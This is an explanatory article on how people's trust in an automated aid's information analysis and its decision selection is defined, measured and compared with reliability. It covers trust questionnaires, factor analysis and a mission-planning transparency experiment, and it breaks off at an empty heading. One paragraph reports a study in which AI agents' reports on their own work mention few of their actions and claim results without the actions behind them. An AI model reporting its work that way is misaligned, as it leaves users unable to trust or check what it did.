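# Trust in an automated system's information analysis and trust in its decisions: how each is measured and whether it matches reliability

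## Two functions of an automated aid, and what well-matched trust means

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something if the system fails. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, as it became clear that operators of aircraft, ships and factories sometimes relied on automation too much and sometimes too little. Much of their work is about how far people trust a system as a whole. But many systems both assess a situation and recommend or choose an action, and a person may trust the same system more for one of these jobs than for the other.

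A hypothetical aid for air traffic controllers collects the position, altitude and speed of every aircraft in a sector. It uses these data to predict that two aircraft will pass too close to each other in six minutes. It then recommends that one of them climb 2,000 feet. A more automated version would also send the instruction to the cockpit without waiting for the controller.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions, which correspond to the steps of the air traffic aid. Information acquisition is the gathering of data. Information analysis combines the data into an assessment of the situation, such as a diagnosis, a prediction or an integrated display. Decision selection recommends or chooses an action, and action implementation carries it out. A system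 can automate each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The air traffic aid might acquire and analyze data with no human help, recommend an action that the controller is free to ignore, and implement nothing. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate. The primary criterion is the effect on human performance, and secondary criteria include reliability and the harm that decisions could cause.

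Researchers often use a coarser split, in which information automation covers acquisition and analysis, and decision automation covers selection and implementation. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) calls the boundary between them critical because earlier research had found that unreliable automation does more harm on the decision side. A person using information automation still has to make the decision and so tends to stay aware of the situation, whereas operators using decision automation may discover that they have trusted it too much when they no longer have the time or information to recover. Because both categories are broad, a comparison of "information" with "decision" automation may actually compare a simple alarm with a machine that acts on its own, neither of which is information analysis or decision selection in the narrower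 sense.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review in the journal *Human Factors*. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, call the review the most cited work on the subject. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See organized these definitions with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude. Reliance is a behavior, meaning what a person does with the system's output, such as accepting a recommendation.

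An acceptance rate is indirect evidence of trust, because workload and self-confidence also change how much people rely on automation, without necessarily changing how much they trust it. A controller may trust the conflict prediction but have no time to consult it, or may find that consulting it takes more effort than it saves. Another controller may doubt a recommended climb but accept it because six other aircraft need attention.

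Lucas and colleagues define trust more broadly than Lee and See, including confidence in a system's ability to complete a task even when its failure would not directly expose the person to harm. The difference matters in laboratory studies, where volunteers often have little at stake. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that studies do not fully build vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude into their procedures, and warned that some may be measuring something other than trust.

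Reliability, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the system. It is the proportion of occasions on which the system performs a stated function correctly. An aid that predicts conflicts and suggests how to resolve them has a separate reliability for each function, so any reliability figure needs to specify which function it describes.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it may lead to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, and it may lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

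Resolution is how precisely trust follows changes in an aid's capability. If an aid's reliability rises from 50% to 95% but a user's trust rises only from 60 to 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, the user has poor resolution. Yet a researcher who tested this user only with an aid of about 61% reliability would find that trust and reliability match almost perfectly. A single well-matched rating is therefore weak evidence that a user's trust follows changes in reliability.

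Functional specificity is the degree to which trust differs between the functions or components of one system. When it is high, a person's trust in each function reflects that function's capability. When it is low, trust reflects the system as a whole, and a failure in one component may lower trust in the others. However, a controller who trusts the predictions more than the recommendations has well-matched trust only if the predictions are better. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows momentary changes in capability rather than only long-term ones.

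A general trust rating may not be a good substitute for specific ones. Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a particular party. Employees' trust in a supervisor, for instance, depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organization depends on perceived support and justice. Whether people distinguish between a machine's functions as they do between supervisors and organizations is an empirical question.

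What a person knows about the system also shapes trust, and here Lee and See distinguish three bases:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. For the air traffic aid this is the record of earlier predictions and recommended climbs.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A controller may know how the aid projects flight paths forward and know nothing about how it ranks possible maneuvers.
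- Purpose is why the designers built the automation, and whether people are using it within that intent. An aid designed to keep aircraft apart at any cost will recommend different maneuvers from one designed to save fuel as well.

Each of the four functions has its own performance, process and purpose as bases for trust. People also infer one basis from another, so a run of bad results can lead a user to suspect the algorithm, and an explanation of the algorithm can lead a user to expect good results. A poor recommendation could therefore make a user distrust the analysis behind it, even when the analysis was sound. Lucas and colleagues report that people who have not yet seen a machine perform commonly assume that it is perfect, and that observed performance begins to compete with this assumption only as they work with the machine. A new user who starts from that assumption has no grounds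 for trusting the machine's analysis and its decisions differently.

### Why trust may differ between analysis and decisions

A controller can often check an aid's analysis, because the screen shows both aircraft, their headings and their altitudes. With a minute to spare, the controller can judge whether the paths will cross. Checking the recommended climb is harder, because the controller would have to compare it with turns, descents and speed changes that the aid did not display, and work out how each would affect the rest of the traffic. Trust in the analysis can therefore depend partly on understanding the process, while trust in the recommendation has to depend more on the aid's past performance. The analysis is no longer easier to check if the aid hides the raw data or the controller is too busy to look.

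Choices, unlike diagnoses, also depend on goals and values. A medical aid may estimate the same probability of disease as a physician but recommend surgery that the physician would not, because it gives more weight to the danger of leaving the disease untreated. The physician may count this recommendation as a mistake, although the program worked as its designers intended. A decision aid will then seem less reliable to its user than to its designers, even if neither has misjudged any fact.

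The two kinds of error also have different consequences. The controller may catch a wrong prediction before anything happens, but a wrong recommendation, once accepted, becomes an instruction to an aircraft. People depend most on a machine when it takes over the task entirely. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, point out that users who delegate a task can no longer accept or reject each output and must accept or reject the system as a whole, which they argue requires more trust. Their argument concerns how much trust people need before they will hand over a task, not how much they have.

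Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review that Pak and colleagues discuss, suggested that decision selection automation might also require more trust because it is complex and opaque. They offered this as a likely explanation of why researchers had studied such automation so much. But decision selection is not the more opaque function in every aid. A neural network that reads an X-ray may be far harder to follow than the short rule that turns its reading into a referral.

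Theory has not settled which function people will trust more. The considerations above suggest that they will trust decision selection less, but Pak and colleagues hypothesized in their study, based on earlier experiments, that people would trust decision automation more than information automation.

One reason to expect better-founded trust in recommendations is that users can often see whether a recommendation worked. After a recommended climb, a controller can see whether the two aircraft stayed apart. The prediction that they would have come too close is much harder to check, because the controller acted on it and so removed the event that would have confirmed it. Other analyses cannot be marked simply right or wrong. An integrated display can be more or less helpful, and a single outcome cannot refute an estimate of 70%. In medicine the situation may be reversed, since a biopsy can settle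 the diagnosis while the wisdom of operating remains a matter of judgment. The function with the clearer feedback therefore varies from task to task. Clearer feedback should bring trust closer to reliability, raising trust in a good function and lowering it in a bad one.

### Two aids with the same record

Some arithmetic shows how much a record of outcomes can conceal. Suppose that the air traffic aid's analysis is right 90% of the time. When the analysis is right, the recommendation is right 80% of the time. When the analysis is wrong, the recommendation is still right 10% of the time, by luck. The overall reliability of the recommendations is

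0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, or 73%.

Suppose a second aid has a less accurate analysis, right only 70% of the time, but always chooses correctly when the analysis is right. When the analysis is wrong, its recommendation is still right 10% of the time, as with the first aid. Its overall reliability is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1, which is also 73%. The two aids compare as follows over 1,000 occasions.

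| Per 1,000 occasions | Original aid | Rival aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right analyses | 900 | 700 |
| Right recommendations after a right analysis | 720 | 700 |
| Right recommendations after a wrong analysis | 10 | 30 |
| All right recommendations | 730 | 730 |
| Wrong recommendations after a wrong analysis | 90 | 270 |
| Wrong recommendations after a right analysis | 180 | 0 |

A third of the original aid's 270 wrong recommendations began with a wrong analysis, and the rest were bad choices from a good analysis. All of the rival's wrong recommendations began with a wrong analysis. A user who sees only whether each recommendation turned out to be right cannot tell which function failed when one is wrong, or tell the two aids apart even after thousands of recommendations.

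Such a user might reasonably give both functions a trust rating of 73 out of 100. If the scale corresponds to percentages, this rating matches the accuracy of either aid's recommendations, but it is 17 points too low for the original aid's analysis and 3 points too high for the rival's. The error matters because the aids need different repairs. Perfect analysis would raise the accuracy of the original aid's recommendations only from 73% to 80%, while always choosing correctly after a right analysis would raise it to 91%. For the rival, perfect analysis would raise it to 100%.

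The example also shows that "the reliability of the decision function" can mean two things. The original aid's recommendations are right 73% of the time overall, which is the relevant figure for a controller who follows them without looking further. A controller who confirms that the analysis is right before considering the recommendation should expect it to be right 80% of the time. A researcher who compares trust with reliability has to choose which figure to use.

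People who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often see outcomes without the steps behind them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined the reports agents write about their own work. These reports mentioned about 9% of the actions the agents had executed and tended to describe outcomes. Most of the unsupported claims found in them were results stated without the action that would have produced them. Many users now rely mainly on the report to learn what an agent did, and it gives them little help in telling a faulty assessment from a faulty choice.

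### What a test of calibration within each function requires

Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers on trust calibration, selected from more than 1,000. To qualify, a paper had to measure trust, define or vary the system's capability, and compare trust with that capability. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. An experimenter studying an aid with two functions has to meet all three conditions for each function.

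An experiment must therefore vary the reliability of each function separately. This is difficult because a recommendation usually depends on an analysis. If an experimenter lowers the accuracy of the original aid's analysis from 90% to 70% and changes nothing else, the success rate of its recommendations falls from 73% to 59%, and a drop in trust could be a response to either change. Comparing the two aids in the table avoids this problem, because their analyses differ in accuracy while their recommendations succeed equally often. A second comparison could hold the accuracy of the analysis at 90% and vary only the quality of the choice. In both comparisons, participants need to find out whether each analysis was right. Otherwise, even an ideally careful participant could not tell which function to trust more or less.

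Researchers must also measure trust in each function separately. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still relies on one global rating. Sixteen of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed used the same general scale of trust in automation. Other questionnaires distinguish performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analyze these parts separately. Even a score for process covers the workings of the whole system rather than its information analysis. One questionnaire, however, has a separate subscale (a group of items scored together) for each of the four functions.

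Behavioral measures cannot easily fill this gap. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying a tool's trustworthiness and measuring reliance, and they have linked the number of times users follow its predictions to both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. Behavior is even harder to interpret when an aid has two functions, because accepting a recommended climb may reflect trust in the aid's prediction, trust in its choice of action, or a wish to get on with other work.

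Finally, the researcher needs a rule for comparing a trust rating with a system's reliability. In most of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, trust counted as calibrated if the group using a highly reliable system trusted it more than the group using an unreliable one did. This rule tests only the order of the ratings, so people could pass it and still trust both systems far too much. Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes. This comes closer to the definition of calibration, although a person whose trust swings widely with every change may be overreacting. Others compare behavior with an ideal. In one experiment, participants could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave them to an aid, and the researchers calculated how many images a participant should delegate at each level of reliability. This method gives a definite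 answer about reliance but not about trust, because a participant may delegate too many images just to save effort.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot prototype with a more explicit rule. It estimates the user's trust, *H*, and the system's trustworthiness, *M*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates the gap *H* − *M*. A gap above a chosen threshold *τ* counts as overtrust, a gap below −*τ* as undertrust, and anything in between as good calibration. The results therefore depend entirely on the two estimates. In the prototype, about 85% of the weight in *H* came from whether users accepted or rejected outputs, and the rest from their own ratings, so *H* mostly measured reliance. *M* started from a general benchmark and was then updated using an observer's judgments rather than measurements of output quality. After 144 logged steps in fifteen sessions, Ding and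 colleagues concluded that a calibration rule should use the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two single numbers. A general benchmark would also be a problem for an aid with two functions, because it would assign the same trustworthiness to both.

Even with good measurements, a trust rating of 5 on a seven-point scale can't be converted into a percentage to compare with reliability. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants how often they think each function is right, which gives answers in the same units as reliability. In Lee and See's scheme, however, such an estimate is a belief about the aid. Trust develops partly from such beliefs, and two people who give the same estimate may differ in their trust. Ordinary trust ratings are better evidence of whether trust changes in the right direction, and by how much, than of exactly how much a person overtrusts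 a function.

Far more experiments have studied trust in automated decisions than trust in automated analysis. Hoff and Bashir reviewed experiments on trust in automation from January 2002 to June 2013 and sorted 127 studies by function. In their count, which Pak and colleagues reproduce, 95 studies (about 75%) concerned decision selection, 25 (about 20%) information analysis, 5 action implementation and 2 information acquisition. Pak and colleagues suggest that the imbalance may reflect the field's concentration on military, security and industrial work, where automation that saves time in making decisions is valuable. The four counts add up to 127, so each study appears under only one function. Comparing trust in analysis with trust in decisions across these studies therefore also means comparing different aids, tasks and participants, any of which could account for a difference in trust.

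## A trust questionnaire with separate scores for each function

The questionnaire that scores trust in each function adapts an older one that scores trust in a system as a whole. Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo devised the older questionnaire, now usually called the Trust in Automation scale, in the late 1990s. It consists of 12 statements about a system, and by 2024 it had more than 1,400 citations on Google Scholar. The adaptation keeps all 12 statements, so any doubt about what the statements measure also applies to the adaptation.

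### From words about trust to 12 statements

Earlier trust questionnaires reflected their designers' theories about what trust consists of. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) started instead from ordinary usage and ran three studies of words. In the first, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote descriptions of trust and distrust and judged whether each of 138 words, taken from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, was related to trust. The researchers added 38 words from the students' descriptions and dropped 60 that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous. They report that 96 words remained, but these figures would leave 116.

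In the second study, 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Each person rated the words for only one of the two and in only one setting, either in general, between people, or between people and automated systems. The average ratings for trust and distrust were almost exactly opposed. For automated systems their correlation was −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension and that one questionnaire could cover both.

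For the third study, the researchers kept the 30 words most strongly related to trust, positively or negatively. Thirty people, ten for each setting, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. The researchers then used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups. "Deception," "lie," "phony," "cheat" and three similar words became "The system is deceptive." "Reliability" fell into a group with "honesty," "promise," "friendship" and "love," which became "The system is reliable." The number of groups was partly a choice, because the researchers had to decide how finely to divide the words.

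Nobody in these studies used the 12 statements to rate a machine. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and recommended testing whether ratings fall as a system's performance gets worse. The scale has an entry, *Trust in Automation*, in the HRI Scale Database (2025), a George Mason University catalog of questionnaires for human–robot interaction. The database's expert reviewers similarly found no reported test of validity (whether the scale measures what it is supposed to), and no account of how the words became statements. The correlation of −0.95 is also about the meanings of words. People may agree that "confidence" and "suspicion" are opposites and still feel some of each toward the same machine.

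Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, the respondent is suspicious of it, the respondent is wary of it, and its actions will have a harmful outcome. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, describe the usual way of scoring the answers. The researcher reverses the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and adds up all 12 numbers for a total between 12 and 84. Some researchers divide the total by 12 to get an average between 1 and 7.

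### Sixteen statements about each of four functions

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) print the four-function version in full in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. In their experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, 45 college students monitored a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers, then filled in the form. The form turns each of the 12 statements into the opening of a sentence, such as "The system is deceptive when…". It adds four more openings, about whether the system is predictable, meets the mission's needs, provides appropriate information, and malfunctions. All four resemble items in a human–robot trust scale the students also completed.

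Each opening has four endings, and respondents rate each resulting statement from 1 to 7. Each ending describes one function: "gathering or filtering information" (information acquisition), "integrating and displaying analyzed information" (information analysis), "suggesting or making decisions" (decision selection), and "executing actions" (action implementation).

The questionnaire's printed form has 16 statements for each of the four functions, so a respondent who completes it gives 64 ratings. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defense review, describes the questionnaire as having 16 items rated on a seven-point scale, which could be read as four statements for each function.

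Some of the sentences fit certain functions badly, so a respondent may score two functions differently because of the wording. A harmful outcome is easy to imagine when a robot executes an action, but it is harder to say what harm its "actions" do while it is gathering information. Similarly, "provides appropriate information" suits a display of analyzed data better than the execution of a maneuver. The ending for decisions also covers both suggestions and orders, although a controller might welcome an aid that suggests a climb and object to one that orders it. The instructions at the top of the form add to the ambiguity by defining this function as making decisions or selecting actions, without mentioning suggestions.

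### One respondent's two scores

Suppose a controller who has used the air traffic aid from the earlier examples gives the following answers for two of the four functions.

| Statement, in short | Counts toward | Analysis | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Distrust | 1 | 1 |
| Underhanded | Distrust | 1 | 1 |
| I am suspicious | Distrust | 2 | 4 |
| I am wary | Distrust | 2 | 6 |
| Harmful outcome | Distrust | 1 | 5 |
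| Malfunctions | Distrust | 2 | 3 |
| I am confident | Trust | 6 | 5 |
| Provides security | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| Has integrity | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| Dependable | Trust | 6 | 5 |
| Reliable | Trust | 6 | 6 |
| I can trust it | Trust | 6 | 5 |
| I am familiar with it | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| Predictable | Trust | 5 | 5 |
| Meets mission needs | Trust | 6 | 6 |
| Appropriate information | Trust | 6 | 5 |

Boyce and colleagues added the ratings for statements where a high rating means trust and subtracted the ratings for the others. For the analysis function, the ten trust ratings add up to 56 and the six distrust ratings to 9, so the subscale score is 56 − 9 = 47. For the decision function, it is 52 − 20 = 32. Scores can range from −32 to 64. A respondent who circles the neutral 4 every time scores 16, so zero is well below neutral.

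The more familiar method is to reverse the six distrust ratings, which adds 48 to each total and gives 95 for analysis and 80 for decisions. Dividing by 16 gives averages of 5.94 and 5.00 on the original scale from 1 to 7. The comparison is the same, but these units are easier to read.

The controller trusts the analysis more by either method. But 11 of the 15 points between the two totals come from the six distrust statements, and 8 of those 11 come from two statements, "I am wary" and "harmful outcome." The controller rates the aid as equally reliable at both functions. The lower score for decisions mostly reflects worry about the consequences of a wrong recommendation, which is reasonable even if recommendations are wrong no more often than predictions. Anyone who compares subscale scores with reliability also needs to look at the answers to individual statements.

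Another reason the published scores from the robot experiment are hard to interpret is that Boyce and colleagues report two sets of subscale averages that do not agree. For the students who saw the least information about the robot, the average for executing actions is higher than for gathering information in the summary table (14.6 and 10.07) but lower in the text (1.65 and 1.93). Dividing every total by the same number would not change the order, so the researchers must have calculated the two sets differently, and they do not explain how. Decisions have the lowest average in every group in both sets, but the size of the gap differs greatly between the two.

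### Whether the subscales measure different things

Scores with different names may measure the same attitude. A respondent with a good general impression of a system could circle 6 in nearly every row, and one with a bad impression could circle 2. The form would then yield four scores per person, but any one of them would predict the other three.

Researchers usually use factor analysis to test whether the subscales measure separate kinds of trust. It uses the correlations between all the answers to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group is taken as a sign of an underlying variable, or factor, and a statement's loading measures how strongly it is tied to that factor. An exploratory analysis estimates the number of factors from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure specified in advance. If the subscales work as intended, ratings of analysis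 should belong to one factor and ratings of decisions to another. If people have only a general impression of the system, one factor should account for most of the variation in both sets of ratings.

Internal consistency is easier to calculate but answers a narrower question, which is how closely the answers within one subscale agree. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For statements with equally spread ratings,

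α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. With 16 statements, an average correlation of only 0.3 gives an alpha of 0.87, which most researchers would consider good. A high alpha does not even guarantee that a scale measures a single thing. In the first study of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), the original 12-item scale had an alpha of 0.94, yet a factor analysis of the same answers found two factors.

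The most important property here is discriminant validity, which a measure has if its scores are distinct from scores for things it is not supposed to measure. Trust in analysis and trust in decisions may well be correlated, because good analysis makes good decisions more likely. But their correlation should be clearly below 1, and a change that affects only one function should mainly affect that function's score. A difference between the average scores for the two functions is weaker evidence of discriminant validity. If every respondent scored decisions one point below analysis, the averages would differ, but both subscales would rank the respondents identically.

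The form's layout makes such tests harder because each opening appears once and the respondent completes it four times. Someone who thinks no machine can be "deceptive" will circle 1 in all four rows, whatever they think of the system's predictions or recommendations. Someone reluctant to say that any machine "has integrity" may circle 3 in all four. These habits make the subscales correlate for reasons unrelated to trust in either function.

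A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people's actual trust in the two functions has a correlation of 0.5. Give each kind of trust a variance (a measure of how much people differ) of 1, of which 0.5 is shared. Now suppose that reactions to the wording add the same amount to both of a person's scores, and that these amounts have a variance of 0.5 and are unrelated to trust. The correlation between the scores becomes

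(0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

The subscales would then look more alike than the attitudes they measure. The layout could also have the opposite effect, because respondents who see the four functions listed together may think they should rate them differently. Random errors would weaken the correlation too. An analyst can partly correct for repeated wording by including it in the statistical model, but this takes a large sample. The full form produces 2,016 correlations between pairs of ratings, and the two subscales for analysis and decisions alone produce 496.

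Boyce and colleagues report neither a factor analysis nor an alpha for the four-function form, and 45 students are far too few for a factor analysis. Bhaskara also cites neither when describing a later experiment by Mercado and colleagues, who analyzed only the subscales for information analysis and decision selection. In that experiment, trust in the aid's decisions was higher when the aid showed its reasoning and uncertainty, while trust in its analysis did not change significantly. This is some evidence that respondents distinguished the two functions, but it does not establish that the subscales measure separate attitudes.

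### Trust and distrust in the original scale

Studies of the original scale bear on how to read the adapted one. Wright and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Spain, Bustamante and Bliss as the first factor analysis of the original scale. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the scale after each of three trials. A model with trust and distrust as two correlated factors fitted their answers better than a model with a single factor or one in which trust and distrust were unrelated.

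Wright and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from six Army studies, in which people worked with an automated system to identify targets and supervise a vehicle. After removing unusable questionnaires, they had 503 responses from 91 participants. The five distrust statements grouped on one factor and the other seven on a second, and the two factors accounted for about 76% of the variation in the answers. Because many participants had completed the scale several times, the researchers repeated the analysis with one response per person and found the same grouping. With the distrust ratings reversed, the correlation between the factors was 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 with one response per person, lower than the value near 1 expected if trust and distrust were simply opposites.

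Part of this separation may come from how the scale is written. The five distrust statements are all unfavorable to the system and come first. A respondent who tends to agree with any statement, or who stops reading carefully, will rate favorable and unfavorable statements similarly, which makes trust and distrust look less opposed than they are. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires with identical answers throughout and many in which the trust and distrust answers seemed to contradict each other. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it may also have removed some people who sincerely felt both trust and distrust.

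They also asked whether the trust and distrust scores are related to different things. In one of the six studies, 20 participants used four versions of a target recognition aid and judged how many errors it made. Lower trust went with more perceived errors in all four versions, but distrust was significantly related to perceived errors in only one. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that distrust is a distinct attitude. With only 20 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so moderate relationships between distrust and perceived errors could easily have gone undetected.

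The statement about familiarity fits the scale least well. It had the lowest loading, 0.34, in the analysis by Spain and colleagues, and its loading was also low in the Army data. This is unsurprising, since a person can be very familiar with a machine that often fails. Other statements overlap too much. Ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90 in the full Army data, and Wright and colleagues suggest that a shorter scale might work as well.

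The 2025 study tested the full scale on 540 people in two online experiments. Participants read a short story about an AI system such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. In the first experiment the system performed well or badly, and in the second it showed high or low integrity, meaning how fairly it operated and how well it served the user's goals. Trust scores clearly reflected these differences, and in the first experiment average trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. Trust scores also predicted whether participants said they would use the system, although nobody had to rely on one. The factor analysis again separated trust from distrust, except that "I am wary" loaded on both factors.

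*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also introduces a version with only three statements. In two further experiments, scores on this short version predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system much as the full scale did. Measuring trust in four functions with three statements each would take only 12 ratings, compared with 64 on the Army form. But the experiments tested the short version as a measure of trust in a whole system, so they don't show whether three statements are enough to separate trust in analysis from trust in decisions.

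These results suggest that each subscale of the four-function form may combine two attitudes, trust and distrust, which would make as many as eight factors across the four functions. A researcher could report separate trust and distrust scores for each function. These would be informative in the invented example, where the controller's average trust rating is only slightly lower for decisions (5.2) than for analysis (5.6), but average distrust rises from 1.5 for analysis to 3.3 for decisions.

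### Why performance, process and purpose are a different division

Other questionnaires divide trust by the reasons for it. Chancey and colleagues published one in 2017, based on Lee and See's distinction between performance, process and purpose. They regrouped statements from an earlier scale of human–computer trust into three subscales, with statements about perceived reliability under performance, those about how well people understand the system under process, and those about faith in it under purpose.

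Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared this questionnaire with the scale by Jian and colleagues. They combined data from four experiments in which 129 students performed flight simulator tasks with an imperfect automated alarm. Because the students answered more than once, the analysis separated differences between people from changes within the same person. They found that performance, process and purpose were distinct factors, as were trust and distrust on the older scale.

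Overall scores on the two questionnaires were only weakly related. The older scale's trust factor weakly or moderately predicted all three subscales of the other questionnaire, but its distrust factor predicted none. In one of the four experiments, the conclusion depended on which questionnaire was used. Students reported more trust on the older scale when they had three tasks to do at once than when they had two, but the questionnaire by Chancey and colleagues showed no such difference. Yamani and colleagues caution that the results come from a simple alarm system and may not hold for more complex machines. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat "trust" scores from different questionnaires as interchangeable.

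Neither questionnaire in that comparison asks about analysis and decisions separately. Performance, process and purpose are each a possible reason to trust the air traffic aid's analysis and a possible reason to trust its decision selection, so there are six separate questions to ask about trust in the aid.

| Reason for trust | Information analysis | Decision selection |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Do predicted conflicts turn out to be real? | Do the recommended maneuvers work? |
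| Process | Does the method of projecting flight paths suit this traffic? | Does the method of ranking maneuvers suit this traffic? |
| Purpose | Did the designers want early warnings, or few false alarms? | Did the designers want the safest maneuver, or the cheapest safe one? |

If one controller rates performance at 6 for analysis and 2 for decisions, and another rates it at 4 for both, averaging gives both controllers a performance score of 4. The four-function form would probably show the difference but would be less helpful in explaining it, because each subscale mixes statements about reliability with others about intent, integrity and familiarity. A low score for decisions could mean that the aid's maneuvers have failed, that the controller cannot follow how it ranks them, or that the controller suspects that it puts fuel savings first.

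## Planning missions for several unmanned vehicles

People may trust an aid's decisions less than its analysis because they cannot see how it ranks its options. Designers can make the aid display more of its reasoning. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested how such displays affect people's choices and trust. Participants planned missions for a group of unmanned vehicles with a software agent that recommended plans. The agent's recommendations were right equally often with every display, so the experiment shows how displaying more reasoning can affect trust when reliability stays the same.

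### The model behind the displays

The displays followed a model of transparency that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. They define transparency as a quality of an interface, namely how well it helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels:

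- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For the air traffic aid in the earlier examples, this would be the recommended climb of 2,000 feet.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints that the agent considered. The aid might show that a turn would bring the aircraft too close to a third one.
- Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are. The aid might show the expected distance between the aircraft after the climb, and how much a change in the wind could alter it.

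The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley described: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In Endsley's theory, each part builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require a display's levels to build on each other, and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

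The model's goal is calibrated trust. Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency," because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

### The missions and the three displays

The experiment simulated a simplified version of IMPACT, a US Defense Department project in which an operator and planning software share decisions about defending a coastal base. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, describes the participants as college students. Each student directed six vehicles: two in the air, two on the ground and two on the water.

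Before each mission, the student monitored the vehicles and received four messages, which could be patrol reports, updates on vehicle status or intelligence from the commander. Two of the four were relevant to the mission. The agent then offered Plan A, its top recommendation, and Plan B, its backup. To choose between them, the student had to weigh the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan against what the commander wanted.

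Every student completed 24 missions, eight with each display. In each set of eight, Plan A was the right choice in five missions and Plan B in the other three. The agent ranked the plans wrongly in those three because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's current intent or new intelligence. Students received this information in alerts, so they could catch the errors if they noticed that it conflicted with Plan A.

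The three displays differed in how much they showed about the recommendation:

- The low-transparency display showed only the basic plan, such as which vehicle would search which sector.
- The medium-transparency display added the agent's reasoning. A text box listed the factors behind Plan A, such as speed, coverage and the environment, and a wheel-shaped graphic represented them as wedges of different sizes and colors.
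- The high-transparency display added predictions and their uncertainty. Uncertain factors appeared as see-through wedges, uncertain vehicles as see-through icons, and a line of text might say that fog could affect speed in unknown ways.

Suppose that the agent recommends its fastest boat, but a message has told the student that the commander now cares more about sensor coverage than speed. The low display shows the choice of boat but not the reason for it. The medium display shows that speed counted heavily in the plan's favor, so the student can recognize that the agent is using an outdated priority. Displaying the reasoning helps because the student has information that the agent lacks. It would help much less if the error were in a calculation that the student could not check.

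### Accepting more, or choosing better

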